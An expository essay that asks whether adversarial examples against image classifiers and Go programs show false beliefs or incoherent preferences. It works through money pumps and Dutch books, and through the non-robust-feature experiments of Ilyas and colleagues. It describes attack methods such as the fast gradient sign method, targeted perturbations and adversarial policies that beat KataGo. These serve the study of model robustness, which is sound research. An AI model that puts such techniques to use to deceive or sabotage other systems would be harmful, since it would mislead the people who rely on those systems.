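# Adversarial examples as misperception: whether worst-case failures show false beliefs or inconsistent preferences

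## Worst-case inputs, beliefs and preferences: the background

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph. An image classifier, which names the object in a picture, can be right about nearly every ordinary photograph and still give an absurd answer after a change too small for a person to see. Game-playing programs fail in a way that looks similar. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program of its time, plays far better than any human. Yet in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games but loses to amateurs.

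The image classifier and the Go program both perform very well on average and very badly in the worst case. This could reflect either of two different problems. The system may have false beliefs about the world, as when the classifier misreads what is in a picture or the Go program takes a doomed group of stones to be safe. Or its preferences may be inconsistent, so that a series of choices it finds acceptable leaves it worse off by its own standards. The two are easy to confuse because people use the word "exploit" for both.

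### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A digital image is a list of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each pixel. A classifier is a function that takes such a list, $x$, and returns a label. Most classifiers compute a probability for each possible label and return the most probable one.

Training begins with a large set of images that people have labelled. A loss function $L$ scores each of the model's answers, and the loss is high when the model gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the average loss. Nothing in this procedure favours patterns that make sense to people. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that a classifier will use any signal that predicts the label, and that "a tail" or "ears" are no more natural to it than any other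 equally predictive pattern.

An attacker turns training around. The parameters now stay fixed and the image changes. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the perturbation set, meaning the changes that the attacker is allowed to make to $x$; a common choice lets every pixel move by at most a fixed amount $\epsilon$. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that does the most damage:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} L_\theta(x + \delta,\, y)$$

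If the model mislabels $x + \delta$, the attacker has found an adversarial example. The label $y$ stays the same, so the definition assumes that no allowed change turns the picture into a picture of something else. Hardly anyone would dispute this assumption for tiny values of $\epsilon$, but it needs checking for larger ones.

Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under the worst allowed change. The two can differ greatly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained logistic regression, a very simple model, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It got 98.4% of unaltered digits right. When they let each pixel change by up to a quarter of its range, it got only about 1% right. The worst change can be computed exactly for a model this simple, so that 1%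 is its robust accuracy.

A non-robust feature is a pattern that predicts the label on ordinary data but that an allowed change to the input can reverse. Researchers disagree about whether such features explain most adversarial examples.

### The first discoveries

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took a correctly classified image, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network give that label. The exact problem is hard, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine that balances the size of the change against the loss on the target label. This method worked for every image they tried, on every network they studied. AlexNet, an early deep network for photographs, labelled a series of altered pictures "ostrich", although it had classified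 all the originals correctly.

The networks tolerate random noise much better than adversarial changes, which suggests that they aren't simply fragile to any disturbance. Szegedy and colleagues covered handwritten digits in noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. On adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large, it got none right. Adversarial changes are rare and lie in particular directions, which a search can find but random noise misses.

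The same changes also fooled other models. Szegedy and colleagues took digits altered to fool one model and tested them on five others, and error rates ranged from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of models. Random noise of comparable size caused almost no additional errors. Some of the examples even fooled networks trained on entirely separate images. So the failure is at least partly common to different models, which is evidence against attributing it to an accident of one training run.

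A year later Goodfellow and colleagues offered an arithmetic explanation. A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If there are $n$ inputs, the weights have average size $m$, and an attacker moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the total shifts by $\epsilon m n$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $m = 0.1$, the shift is about 0.8 for a small image of 784 pixels and 150 for a colour photograph with 150,000 numbers, although no single number changes by more than 0.01. Deep networks are not linear, but designers build them to behave in nearly linear ways because this makes them easier to train.

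The explanation also yields a cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method. It computes how the loss $J$ responds to each pixel and moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

With each pixel again allowed to change by up to a quarter of its range, this made one neural network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Training the network on such examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%, but its confidence in the remaining mistakes was still high.

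Goodfellow and colleagues argued from this that even classifiers which excel on test data have not learned the concepts that determine the right label. They called the result a "Potemkin village" that looks sound only on inputs that are common in the data. This is roughly a diagnosis of false belief, which is natural for a classifier, since its outputs are probabilities and it has nothing that looks much like a preference. The experiments show that classifiers can be confidently wrong, but the claim about concepts goes further.

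### Credences, utilities and what it takes to be wrong

To say anything exact about beliefs and preferences, one needs a way to keep them apart. Expected utility theory supplies it. A credence is the probability that an agent gives to a claim, and a utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the credence in each possible state of the world, times the utility of what the act would bring about in that state, summed over the states:

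$$EU(A) = \sum_{s} P(s)\, U(\text{outcome of } A \text{ in } s)$$

This simple form assumes that the act does not affect which state obtains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The walker's credence in rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying the umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

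Now suppose the walker leaves the umbrella at home and gets soaked. A broken barometer could have lowered the walker's credence in rain to 0.3. Leaving the umbrella would then have an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 = 7, and it would be the sensible choice given that mistake. Different tastes could explain the choice equally well. The encyclopedia entry also gives utilities of 4, 2 and 8 for the same three outcomes, which keeps their order. With the credence back at 0.6, leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it. An onlooker who sees only a wet walker cannot tell which explanation is true, and the walker's preferences are consistent in both.

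The same separation applies to machines. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a drone that delivers pizza. Its goal is harmless, but its map marks a highway as the delivery address, so it sets the pizza down in traffic. The fault is in its world model, meaning whatever in a system represents how things are and what its actions would cause. Levine also notes that, without further assumptions, an observer cannot infer both the goal and the world model from behaviour alone, because many pairings of the two would produce the same behaviour.

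### Incoherent preferences, money pumps and Dutch books

An agent has incoherent preferences when no single utility function can represent them. The simplest example is a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A's utility would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which is impossible. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a utility function exists if an agent meets four conditions. The agent can compare any two options (completeness), has no cycles in its preferences (transitivity), does not abruptly reverse its choices when probabilities change slightly (continuity), and does not change its preference between two options when both are mixed with the same third option (independence).

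A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off for certain by its own preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes an agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples. If it starts with an apple, it will pay a cent to swap the apple for a quince, another cent to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to get the apple back. It then has the same apple and three cents less.

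An agent can be money-pumped without being ignorant of anything. The definition in *Money-Pump Arguments* requires that the agent pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what decisions it would face. Without the condition about advance knowledge, anyone who unknowingly bought a bad used car would count as having incoherent preferences.

A Dutch book is the counterpart for credences. It is a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own credences but together lose money however things turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of an agent with credence 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its denial. The agent will pay 51 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the claim is true, and 51 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is false. Exactly one of the bets pays out, so the agent spends $1.02 and gets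 back $1. The entry also sets out the general result that credences that break the laws of probability always allow a Dutch book, and the converse, that credences that obey those laws do not, given suitable limits on which bets count.

Dutch books complicate the contrast between false beliefs and inconsistent preferences, since they arise from inconsistent beliefs. Inconsistent beliefs still differ from false ones. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.01 and no rain 0.99, in a town where it rains every day, is very inaccurate but coherent. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) considers the reverse case, a predictor whose present valuation of a payoff differs from the valuation it expects to have after an update. If the two underlying distributions lie a distance $D$ apart, on a scale from 0 to 1, a bettor can take at most a share $D/(1+D)$ of its starting wealth for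 certain, or a fifth when $D$ is 0.25. The paper adds that this sure loss does not imply that either prediction is inaccurate.

### Exploitation in games

In games the attacker cannot edit what the other player sees and has to act within the rules. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) introduced the adversarial policy for this setting, a way of acting that is trained to make one particular opponent, the victim, fail through legal play. The attacker usually holds the victim fixed, as a company does when it tests a system and then releases it unchanged. This helps the attacker greatly, because the victim's responses become part of the environment and beating it becomes an ordinary single-player learning problem.

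A policy's exploitability is how much better a best-responding opponent does against it than the value of the game, which is the result of perfect play by both sides. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the value of the game is 0. A player who always throws rock has an exploitability of 1, since the opponent can throw paper every time, and a player who throws at random has an exploitability of 0. Go has roughly $10^{172}$ possible positions, so nobody can compute a Go program's exploitability exactly, and a winning adversarial policy gives only a lower bound on it. Results for Go also depend on how far the program looks ahead, which researchers measure in visits, the number of positions it searches before each move.

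The player who always throws rock may have coherent preferences, ranking a win above a draw and a draw above a loss, with no cycles. Perhaps it believes that its opponent will keep throwing scissors. So a player can be highly exploitable in the game-theoretic sense and still be immune to every money pump.

### Why the difference matters

According to one argument in AI safety, which uses the other sense of "exploitable", agents with circular preferences lose resources to anyone who notices. Designers and competitors weed out such losses, so capable systems will be pushed to stop being exploitable and will come to act like expected-utility maximisers. Levine gives a cautious recent version, in which competition "may" select for such agents over time. The objection is that no theorem establishes this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers what follows if preferences meet the four conditions,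 and it contains nothing about losing money. Money-pump arguments are meant to supply that connection, but they need further assumptions. For example, an agent that has no preference between some options violates completeness, but if it can plan ahead, it can avoid the pumps that target this violation by never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down.

AI Impacts makes the more limited claim that there is a pressure towards coherence, which may often be too weak to matter. To reform itself, an agent would have to be able to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough to care, want to fix it, and be able to change its own preferences.

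Worst-case failures are plentiful, but their bearing on this argument depends on what causes them. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, list Go programs, image classifiers and large language models among the systems that still fail badly on adversarial inputs. If a superhuman Go program loses because its preferences are incoherent, then great skill can coexist with incoherence, which is a problem for the argument. If it loses because it misjudges the board, the loss neither weakens nor supports the argument. Fixing the fault would make the program more accurate, and its preferences may have been coherent all along.

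The loss looks the same whether it comes from false beliefs or inconsistent preferences. The definition of a money pump could separate the two cases, because it requires that the attack would still work on a victim that knew everything the attacker knew.

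## Telling a false belief from an inconsistent preference after a loss

A money pump must work even on a fully informed victim, which suggests two tests for sorting losses by their cause. In the informed-attacker test, we check whether the attacker needed to know something about the world that the agent did not. In the belief-correction test, we check whether correcting the agent's belief, without changing its preferences, would have prevented the loss.

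The informed-attacker test comes from the literature on Dutch books. *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* (Armendt 1993) describes a cunning bettor who knows the agent's announced odds but "has no information about the world the agent lacks". The bookie in a 1991 paper by David Christensen on the same arguments likewise knows only the agent's degrees of belief. The restriction is needed because anyone can lose to a bettor who has already seen the result of the race. If the bettor has no such advantage and is still certain to win, the fault must lie in the agent's own odds or degrees of belief. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) applies the same restriction to preferences.

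The belief-correction test follows from the expected utility formula, which has separate terms for credences and utilities. One can hold the utilities fixed, substitute a more accurate credence, and check whether the agent would still have made the losing choice.

### Three losses

Take an agent that buys spare parts on the strength of photographs. It values a genuine part at 100 and a fake at 0, and the asking price is 60. The seller has a fake. He alters its photograph slightly, and the agent's credence that the part is genuine comes out at 0.95. Buying then looks worth

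$$0.95 \times 100 + 0.05 \times 0 - 60 = 35,$$

so the agent buys, and it is down 60. The unaltered photograph would have produced a credence of 0.02. Buying would have looked worth −58, and the agent would have refused.

The seller had to know that the part was a fake. If he had shared the buyer's credence of 0.95 and valued parts as the buyer does, he would not have sold something worth 95 to him for 60. Changing the belief alone also removes the loss, because the buyer would refuse at any credence below 0.6, even with the same ordinary preferences.

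Another agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Like the agent with the three fruits, it pays for every swap. At 1 per swap, going from A to C to B and back to A leaves it 3 poorer. All three items are what they seem, so the agent has no false belief about them to correct.

One could object that the trader knew which offers were coming and the agent did not. An agent that knows the offers and plans ahead can avoid the loss. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz work backwards from the last offer. An agent holding B would pay to get A, so trading C for B would leave it with A minus the payment. The agent prefers C to that, so it makes the first swap and stops at C, without paying for something it could have kept for free.

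They then reorder the offers so that planning doesn't help. The agent again starts with A, and it knows every offer in advance. The trader first offers to let it pay 1 to keep A. If it refuses, he offers B for A, and if it refuses that too, he offers C for A. Accepting any offer ends the trading. At the last offer the agent would take C, because it prefers C to A. At the middle offer it is therefore choosing between B and C, and would take B. So at the start it is choosing between B and A minus 1. It prefers A even at that price, so it pays to keep what it already owns. If a difference of one cent never reverses any of its preferences, the trader can use a longer list of offers to take a million dollars from it in the same way.

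A third agent has a credence of 0.7 that a part is genuine and 0.5 that it is not. A unit bet on a claim pays 1 if the claim is true, so the agent regards 0.7 and 0.5 as fair prices for the two bets and buys both for 1.2. Exactly one bet pays out, so the agent loses 0.2 whether or not the part is genuine, and the bookie doesn't need to know which is true.

This bettor only wants more money, so its preferences are consistent. Changing its credences would remove the loss, as it would for the buyer, but the bettor needs no evidence to make the change. If it moves to 0.6 and 0.4, the two bets together cost 1 and return 1, although it may still be badly wrong about the part. Making the credences add up to 1 would not help the buyer, whose credences of 0.95 and 0.05 already do. The possible diagnoses are therefore false beliefs, incoherent beliefs and inconsistent preferences.

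| Agent | Loss | Did the attacker need to know more? | Would correcting beliefs remove the loss? | Diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer shown an altered photograph | 60 | Yes | Yes | False belief |
| Swapper with cyclic preferences | 3 per round | No | No | Incoherent preferences |
| Bettor with credences 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.2 | No | Yes | Incoherent beliefs |

The remaining combination, a yes followed by a no, should not arise, because an attack that depends on the agent's ignorance stops working once the agent learns what it was missing.

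Rabinowicz, in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*, argues that schemes like those used against the swapper and the bettor succeed only against agents that decide on each offer separately. If offered the whole package at once, the bettor would see that it was paying 1.2 for a certain return of 1, and the swapper would see that it was paying 3 for nothing. Both would refuse, although their credences and preferences would be as inconsistent as before. So a failed attempt at exploitation doesn't show that an agent is coherent. Armendt argues that the loss in a Dutch book illustrates a flaw that the agent has whether or not anybody exploits it. Following Frank Ramsey, he traces this flaw to valuing one option in two ways.

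### How common are incoherent beliefs?

Inconsistent probabilities are common in language models. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's return would fall in various ranges, usually with one question per session. They computed the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee at the stated odds. In one set of answers, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they total only 0.7833. A bettor who buys a third of a unit on each of the two smaller ranges and sells a third of a unit on the full range makes about 0.011, whatever the stock does.

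The calculation uses only the stated probabilities and the logical relations between the events, not what the stock later did, so the attacker needs no private information. The guaranteed profit per unit staked also equals the smallest change that would make the stated probabilities coherent, where the size of a change is the largest shift in any single probability. The bettor with credences of 0.7 and 0.5 loses 0.2 on two units, or 0.1 per unit, and each credence has to move by 0.1 to reach the coherent values 0.6 and 0.4.

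On a basic set of questions, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with mean squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, although coherence does not guarantee accuracy.

The earlier *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) also defined inconsistency as the profit a bettor can guarantee, and counted a set of forecasts as failing when that profit reached 0.01.

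Cyclic preferences seem to be rarer. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), several models chose between options on separate menus, answering each time with a single token, and their choices rarely formed cycles. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ, and the paper doesn't establish whether the preferences persist when a model deliberates. Still, this evidence suggests that when a language model's choices guarantee a loss, its probabilities are more likely to be at fault than its preferences.

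### An attacker who wins every time

A seller with a working perturbation can sell the buyer one fake after another and profit on every sale. This closely resembles a money pump, so the difference between the buyer and the swapper might seem to be only one of wording.

The seller's profit is certain given the actual state of the world, in which the part is a fake. But the buyer has a credence of 0.95 that the part is genuine, in which case it would gain 40. The bettor who holds both unit bets, by contrast, loses 0.2 whether or not the part is genuine.

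Mahtani gives a simple example in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*. Betty is certain that someone has tossed a fair coin, but she cannot see how it landed. She pays 50 pence for a bet that returns a pound on heads. A bookie who had seen the coin and offered this bet only after tails would beat her every time. Yet Betty is coherent, and she should have a credence of 0.5 in heads. Mahtani quotes Peter Milne's remark that such a bookie "has not guaranteed profit on all possible outcomes, just on the actual one". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a similar proposal to count a loss as "sure" only if it does not depend on contingent facts. Under this proposal, a loss that depends on whether a given part is a fake is not sure, because that is a contingent fact.

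The following case makes the objection harder to answer. Suppose an agent starts the morning with a credence of 0.5 that a cricket match will be cancelled, and dark clouds raise this to 0.75 by lunchtime. A bookie who foresaw the change could buy a unit bet on cancellation from the agent for 0.50 and sell an identical bet back at lunchtime for 0.75. The agent then loses 0.25 whether or not the match goes ahead, although it did nothing wrong. Mahtani concludes that the bookie must not know in advance how the agent's credences will change. Knowing what the agent will believe later has to count as knowing something about the world. This matters for adversarial examples because an attacker who decides when a classifier sees an altered picture has that kind of foresight.

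A bookie can also exploit an agent's uncertainty about its own current beliefs. In Mahtani's example, Charlotte has a credence of 0.75 that London is a capital city, but she is only 80% sure that 0.75 is her credence. A bookie who can read her mind gives her 80 pence, and she promises to pay a pound if her credence is 0.75. She is certain to lose 20 pence. Mahtani thinks Charlotte may still be coherent, because a coherent agent can be unsure of truths about itself, just as it can be unsure of its blood group. Attackers who use a classifier's gradients have a similar advantage. They compute from its parameters how the output will respond to each pixel, while an ordinary classifier has no credences about its own parameters.

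Mahtani solves this by hiding the meaning of the claims from the bookie, who sees only their logical form and the agent's credences. An agent is then incoherent only if it would accept some set of bets that loses money under every interpretation of the claims. An agent with credences of 0.7 in a claim and 0.5 in its negation would accept such a set. The buyer's purchase doesn't lose money under every interpretation, because if "this part is genuine" meant that whales are mammals, a bet on it at 60 to win 100 would pay. Briggs similarly distinguishes Dutch books that reveal incoherence from others that reveal only self-doubt.

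### Fraud, force and bad luck

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, points out that people who take advantage of others seldom do it by exploiting their victims' cyclic preferences. Fraudsters give people false information, and skilled investors profit from those who understand the market less well. Both methods would work on an agent that satisfied every axiom of expected utility theory. The buyer could be such an agent, since it correctly calculated an expected gain of 35 and acted on it.

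Bales raises the point against the argument that capable AI systems will become expected-utility maximisers in order to avoid exploitation. Removing every inconsistency from a system's preferences would protect it less than the argument implies, because an attacker who can't money-pump it can still lie to it. Teaching the system about financial markets might be a better use of the effort. By the same reasoning, if perfectly coherent agents also fall for altered photographs, being deceived by one is no evidence of incoherent preferences.

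Bales's list also includes threats and violence, which the two tests don't handle well. A robber with a gun needs no private information, and correcting the victim's beliefs would not prevent the loss. Both answers are no, as they are for the swapper, yet handing over the wallet is a sensible choice for someone with consistent preferences. The tests should therefore apply only to losses that the agent could have avoided without any sacrifice, a condition that *Money-Pump Arguments* includes in its definition. This excludes the robbery, because the victim could not safely refuse, but still covers the swapper, who could have kept A.

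The belief-correction test also needs a way to set aside bad luck. Betty would have kept her 50 pence had she known that the coin landed tails, so the test traces her loss to her beliefs, even though they were exactly right given her evidence. The same is true of almost any losing gamble. A failure should therefore count as misperception only if the agent could also have reached a better credence from the evidence it had. The buyer meets this condition if a person looking at the same altered photograph would still see a fake. If the seller had instead sent a photograph of a different, genuine part, the buyer would have lost the same 60 without misperceiving anything.

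### Why choices alone are not enough

The examples so far have specified the agents' credences and utilities, but someone who sees only their choices often cannot tell odd beliefs from odd preferences, as with the walker who got wet. The buyer's purchase fits equally well with a credence of 0.02 that the part is genuine and a value of 70 for a fake. A film studio might value a fake that highly if it only needed the part to look right. Buying would then be worth 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 70 = 70.6, well above the price, and the buyer would not have lost anything.

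The swapper may also have consistent preferences. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to trade an apple for a banana, another to trade the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. Perhaps it wants a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three. Its preferences are not cyclic if the outcomes include times. Bales argues more generally that any behaviour maximises expected utility for some choice of probabilities and utilities, so the claim that an agent maximises expected utility has no content unless something constrains both the probabilities and the utilities.

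*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how researchers supply the constraints. They can assume they know an agent's rewards and recover its beliefs, or assume its beliefs match the true probabilities and recover its rewards. Recovering rewards also requires further assumptions. With 10 situations and 3 possible actions in each, there are 30 unknown rewards, but the agent's choice probabilities give only 20 independent numbers, because the three probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. If an assumption is wrong, the estimated rewards can fit every observed choice and still lead to wrong predictions of what the agent would do in new circumstances.

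More observation does not always help. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that when an agent's degree of rationality is unknown, its behaviour cannot be split uniquely into what it wants and how it plans. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because it fails to rule out some wrong explanations that would lead to very bad decisions. Solving it requires assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which observation alone cannot supply.

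With such assumptions, people and programs can often infer beliefs and preferences from behaviour reasonably well. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), a program inferred preferences, beliefs and biases together from an agent's movements around a simple grid. It explained odd choices by false beliefs or strong temptations, much as human judges did, though a handful of moves often fit several explanations. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models two people who share a goal but choose differently because they disagree about how a robot can best achieve it. A method that allows for mistaken beliefs recovered the same goal from both sets of choices. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that a world model guides the agent, and derive limits on how well its past behaviour can predict what it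 will do in new environments.

Changing something and watching what happens works better. Levine gives the example of an agent choosing between two treatments when a hidden variable determines which one works. If we know that the agent cares only about curing the patient, the point at which it switches treatments reveals its estimates of their effects. The same method works on the buyer. Suppose we know that it values genuine parts at 100 and fakes at 0, and we raise the price until it stops buying. It will stop at 95 when it sees the altered photograph and at 2 when it sees the original, so its credences that the part is genuine are 0.95 and 0.02. Levine also presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt that extends the idea. If an agent keeps succeeding while someone rearranges the causal mechanisms around it, it must have a causal model of them, and we can extract that model from its choices.

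If a system exposes its credences, we don't have to infer them from its behavior. Suppose the buyer consists of a classifier that outputs a probability and a separate program that decides whether to buy. An engineer can run the belief-correction test directly by changing the classifier's output from 0.95 to 0.02, leaving everything else alone, and checking whether the system still buys. A similar test is possible with a Go program that estimates its chance of winning.

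False beliefs are harder to tell from inconsistent preferences in language models. The models will state a probability when asked, but Andrews and Sarkar warn that stated probabilities may not meaningfully correspond to beliefs, and they found that irrelevant details in a prompt could increase incoherence tenfold. The distinction is harder still to draw in a network trained to go straight from photographs to purchases, because it may have no separate number for "probably genuine" that an engineer could overwrite. Someone would first have to find out whether anything inside the network represents that probability.

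## Checking whether the perturbation carries real information: non-robust features

When an engineer lowers the classifier's output from 0.95 to 0.02 and the purchase stops, we learn that a false credence caused the loss, but not where that credence came from. The altered photograph may have exploited a quirk of the network's parameters that has nothing to do with spare parts. Or the seller may have added a pattern that correlates with genuine parts in ordinary photographs, and the classifier's output was a reasonable inference from it.

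Ilyas and colleagues argue that much adversarial vulnerability comes from non-robust features, which are real patterns in the data. Classifiers rely on these patterns because they help predict the correct label, so an attacker can mislead a classifier by faking them.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

In a task with two classes, the label $y$ is +1 or −1. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. It could measure how furry the picture looks, or be a weighted sum of pixels that means nothing to a person. Ilyas and colleagues rescale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 so that the numbers are comparable.

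A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but does not meet the second for any $\gamma \ge 0$. It indicates the right class on ordinary images but, on average, the wrong one under attack.

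The definition of a non-robust feature includes the perturbation set $\Delta(x)$, so whether a feature counts as non-robust depends on which changes people decide to allow. They usually allow changes that they would not notice. The data alone does not show which features are non-robust, which is why Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a human phenomenon.

### Why ordinary training uses both kinds

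In this framework a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds a constant $b$, and predicts the sign of the total. The simplest training loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,y \cdot \Big(b + \sum_{f} w_f\, f(x)\Big)\Big]$$

Suppose two features each have a usefulness of 0.6, but an attacker can lower the agreement of the first by only 0.1 and that of the second by 1. If the two classes are equally common, $b$ drops out and the loss is $-0.6w_1 - 0.6w_2$. The features are interchangeable in this formula because it doesn't depend on what an attacker could do, so training gives weight to both.

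Adversarial training replaces the loss on each image with the loss under the worst allowed change:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

If the attacker can change both features at once, the loss in the example becomes $-0.5w_1 + 0.4w_2$. Any positive weight on the second feature now increases the loss, so training pushes that weight towards zero. The classifier stops using a feature that helps on ordinary images, so its standard accuracy usually falls.

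Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a case in which the classifier has learned everything correctly. Each class produces inputs from a normal distribution, and ordinary training recovers the true means and variances. Some invented numbers show how an attack can still succeed. Let an input consist of two independent measurements. In class +1 the first averages 1, with a standard deviation of 1, and the second averages 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. In class −1 the averages are −1 and −0.1. Both measurements are equally informative, because each average lies one standard deviation from zero. For a typical member of class +1, with measurements of 1 and 0.1, the log odds in favour of the right class are

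$$2\left(\frac{1 \times 1}{1^2} + \frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1^2}\right) = 4,$$

which is a probability of 0.98. Now let an attacker move each measurement by 0.2. The first falls to 0.8, which hardly matters, but the second falls to −0.1, the typical value for the other class. The log odds become $2(0.8 - 1) = -0.4$, and the probability drops to 0.40. The classifier gets the answer wrong after applying Bayes' rule correctly to the true distributions.

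Ilyas and colleagues use a version of the model that limits the total size of the attacker's change. They prove that adversarial training then keeps the true means but overstates the variances. The overstatement matters most for measurements that vary little, like the second one here. In effect, the classifier learns to treat a precise measurement as imprecise because an attacker might alter it.

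### Removing non-robust features from the training images

Real photographs don't come with a list of their features, so the experiments use trained networks as a substitute. The main ones use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker can make a change of Euclidean length at most $\epsilon$. This length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by about 0.009.

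If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, a training set without them should produce a robust classifier even under ordinary training. To build such a set, Ilyas and colleagues first trained a network adversarially. They treated the outputs of its second-to-last layer, $g(x)$, as the features that a robust network uses. For each training image $x$ they then picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels, over 1,000 steps, to bring its features as close as possible to those of $x$:

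$$\min_{x_r} \lVert g(x_r) - g(x) \rVert_2$$

They gave the resulting image, $x_r$, the same label as $x$. Because the starting image was chosen at random, whatever remained of it was unrelated to that label on average, so only the robust network's features should predict the label. They then trained a new network on these "robustified" images in the ordinary way and tested it on normal photographs.

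As a control, they repeated the procedure with the features of an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

| Training method and images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, $\epsilon = 0.25$ | Robust accuracy, $\epsilon = 0.5$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
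| Ordinary training, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on robustified images raised robust accuracy from about 4% to 48% at the smaller perturbation limit. Training on the control images produced almost no robustness, so rebuilding the images does not help by itself. Vulnerability therefore depends on the training data as well as the training method.

The new network was still much less robust than the adversarially trained one, partly because the robustified images are unlike real ones. At the smaller perturbation limit, its robust accuracy was 77% on the robustified training images, 62% on robustified images it had not seen, and 48% on normal test photographs.

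### Training on images that look mislabelled

The robustified set shows that removing some features makes a classifier more robust, but not that an attacker's perturbations contain anything informative. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples alone.

They took each training photograph, say of a dog, and chose a target class $t$, say "truck". They searched for a change of length at most 0.5 that made an ordinary network classify the photograph as a truck:

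$$x_{adv} = \arg\min_{\lVert x' - x\rVert \le \epsilon} L(x',\, t)$$

Then they labelled the altered photograph "truck" and put it in a new training set. To a person, the set looks like normal photographs with wrong labels. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

Suppose a bank clerk is trained only on forged notes, each labelled with the currency it imitates. If the clerk can then sort real money, the forgers must have copied marks that real money carries. If the forgeries had worked only because of a quirk in one scanner, the clerk would have learned nothing useful.

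Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reason similarly in *Discussion and Author Responses*. Suppose a classifier gives a large weight to a feature that is useless on natural images. An attacker can exploit that weight, but a new network trained on the resulting examples would learn the same useless feature and do badly on natural images.

When targets were chosen at random, the new network classified 63.3% of normal CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It got 87.9% right on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine broad classes.

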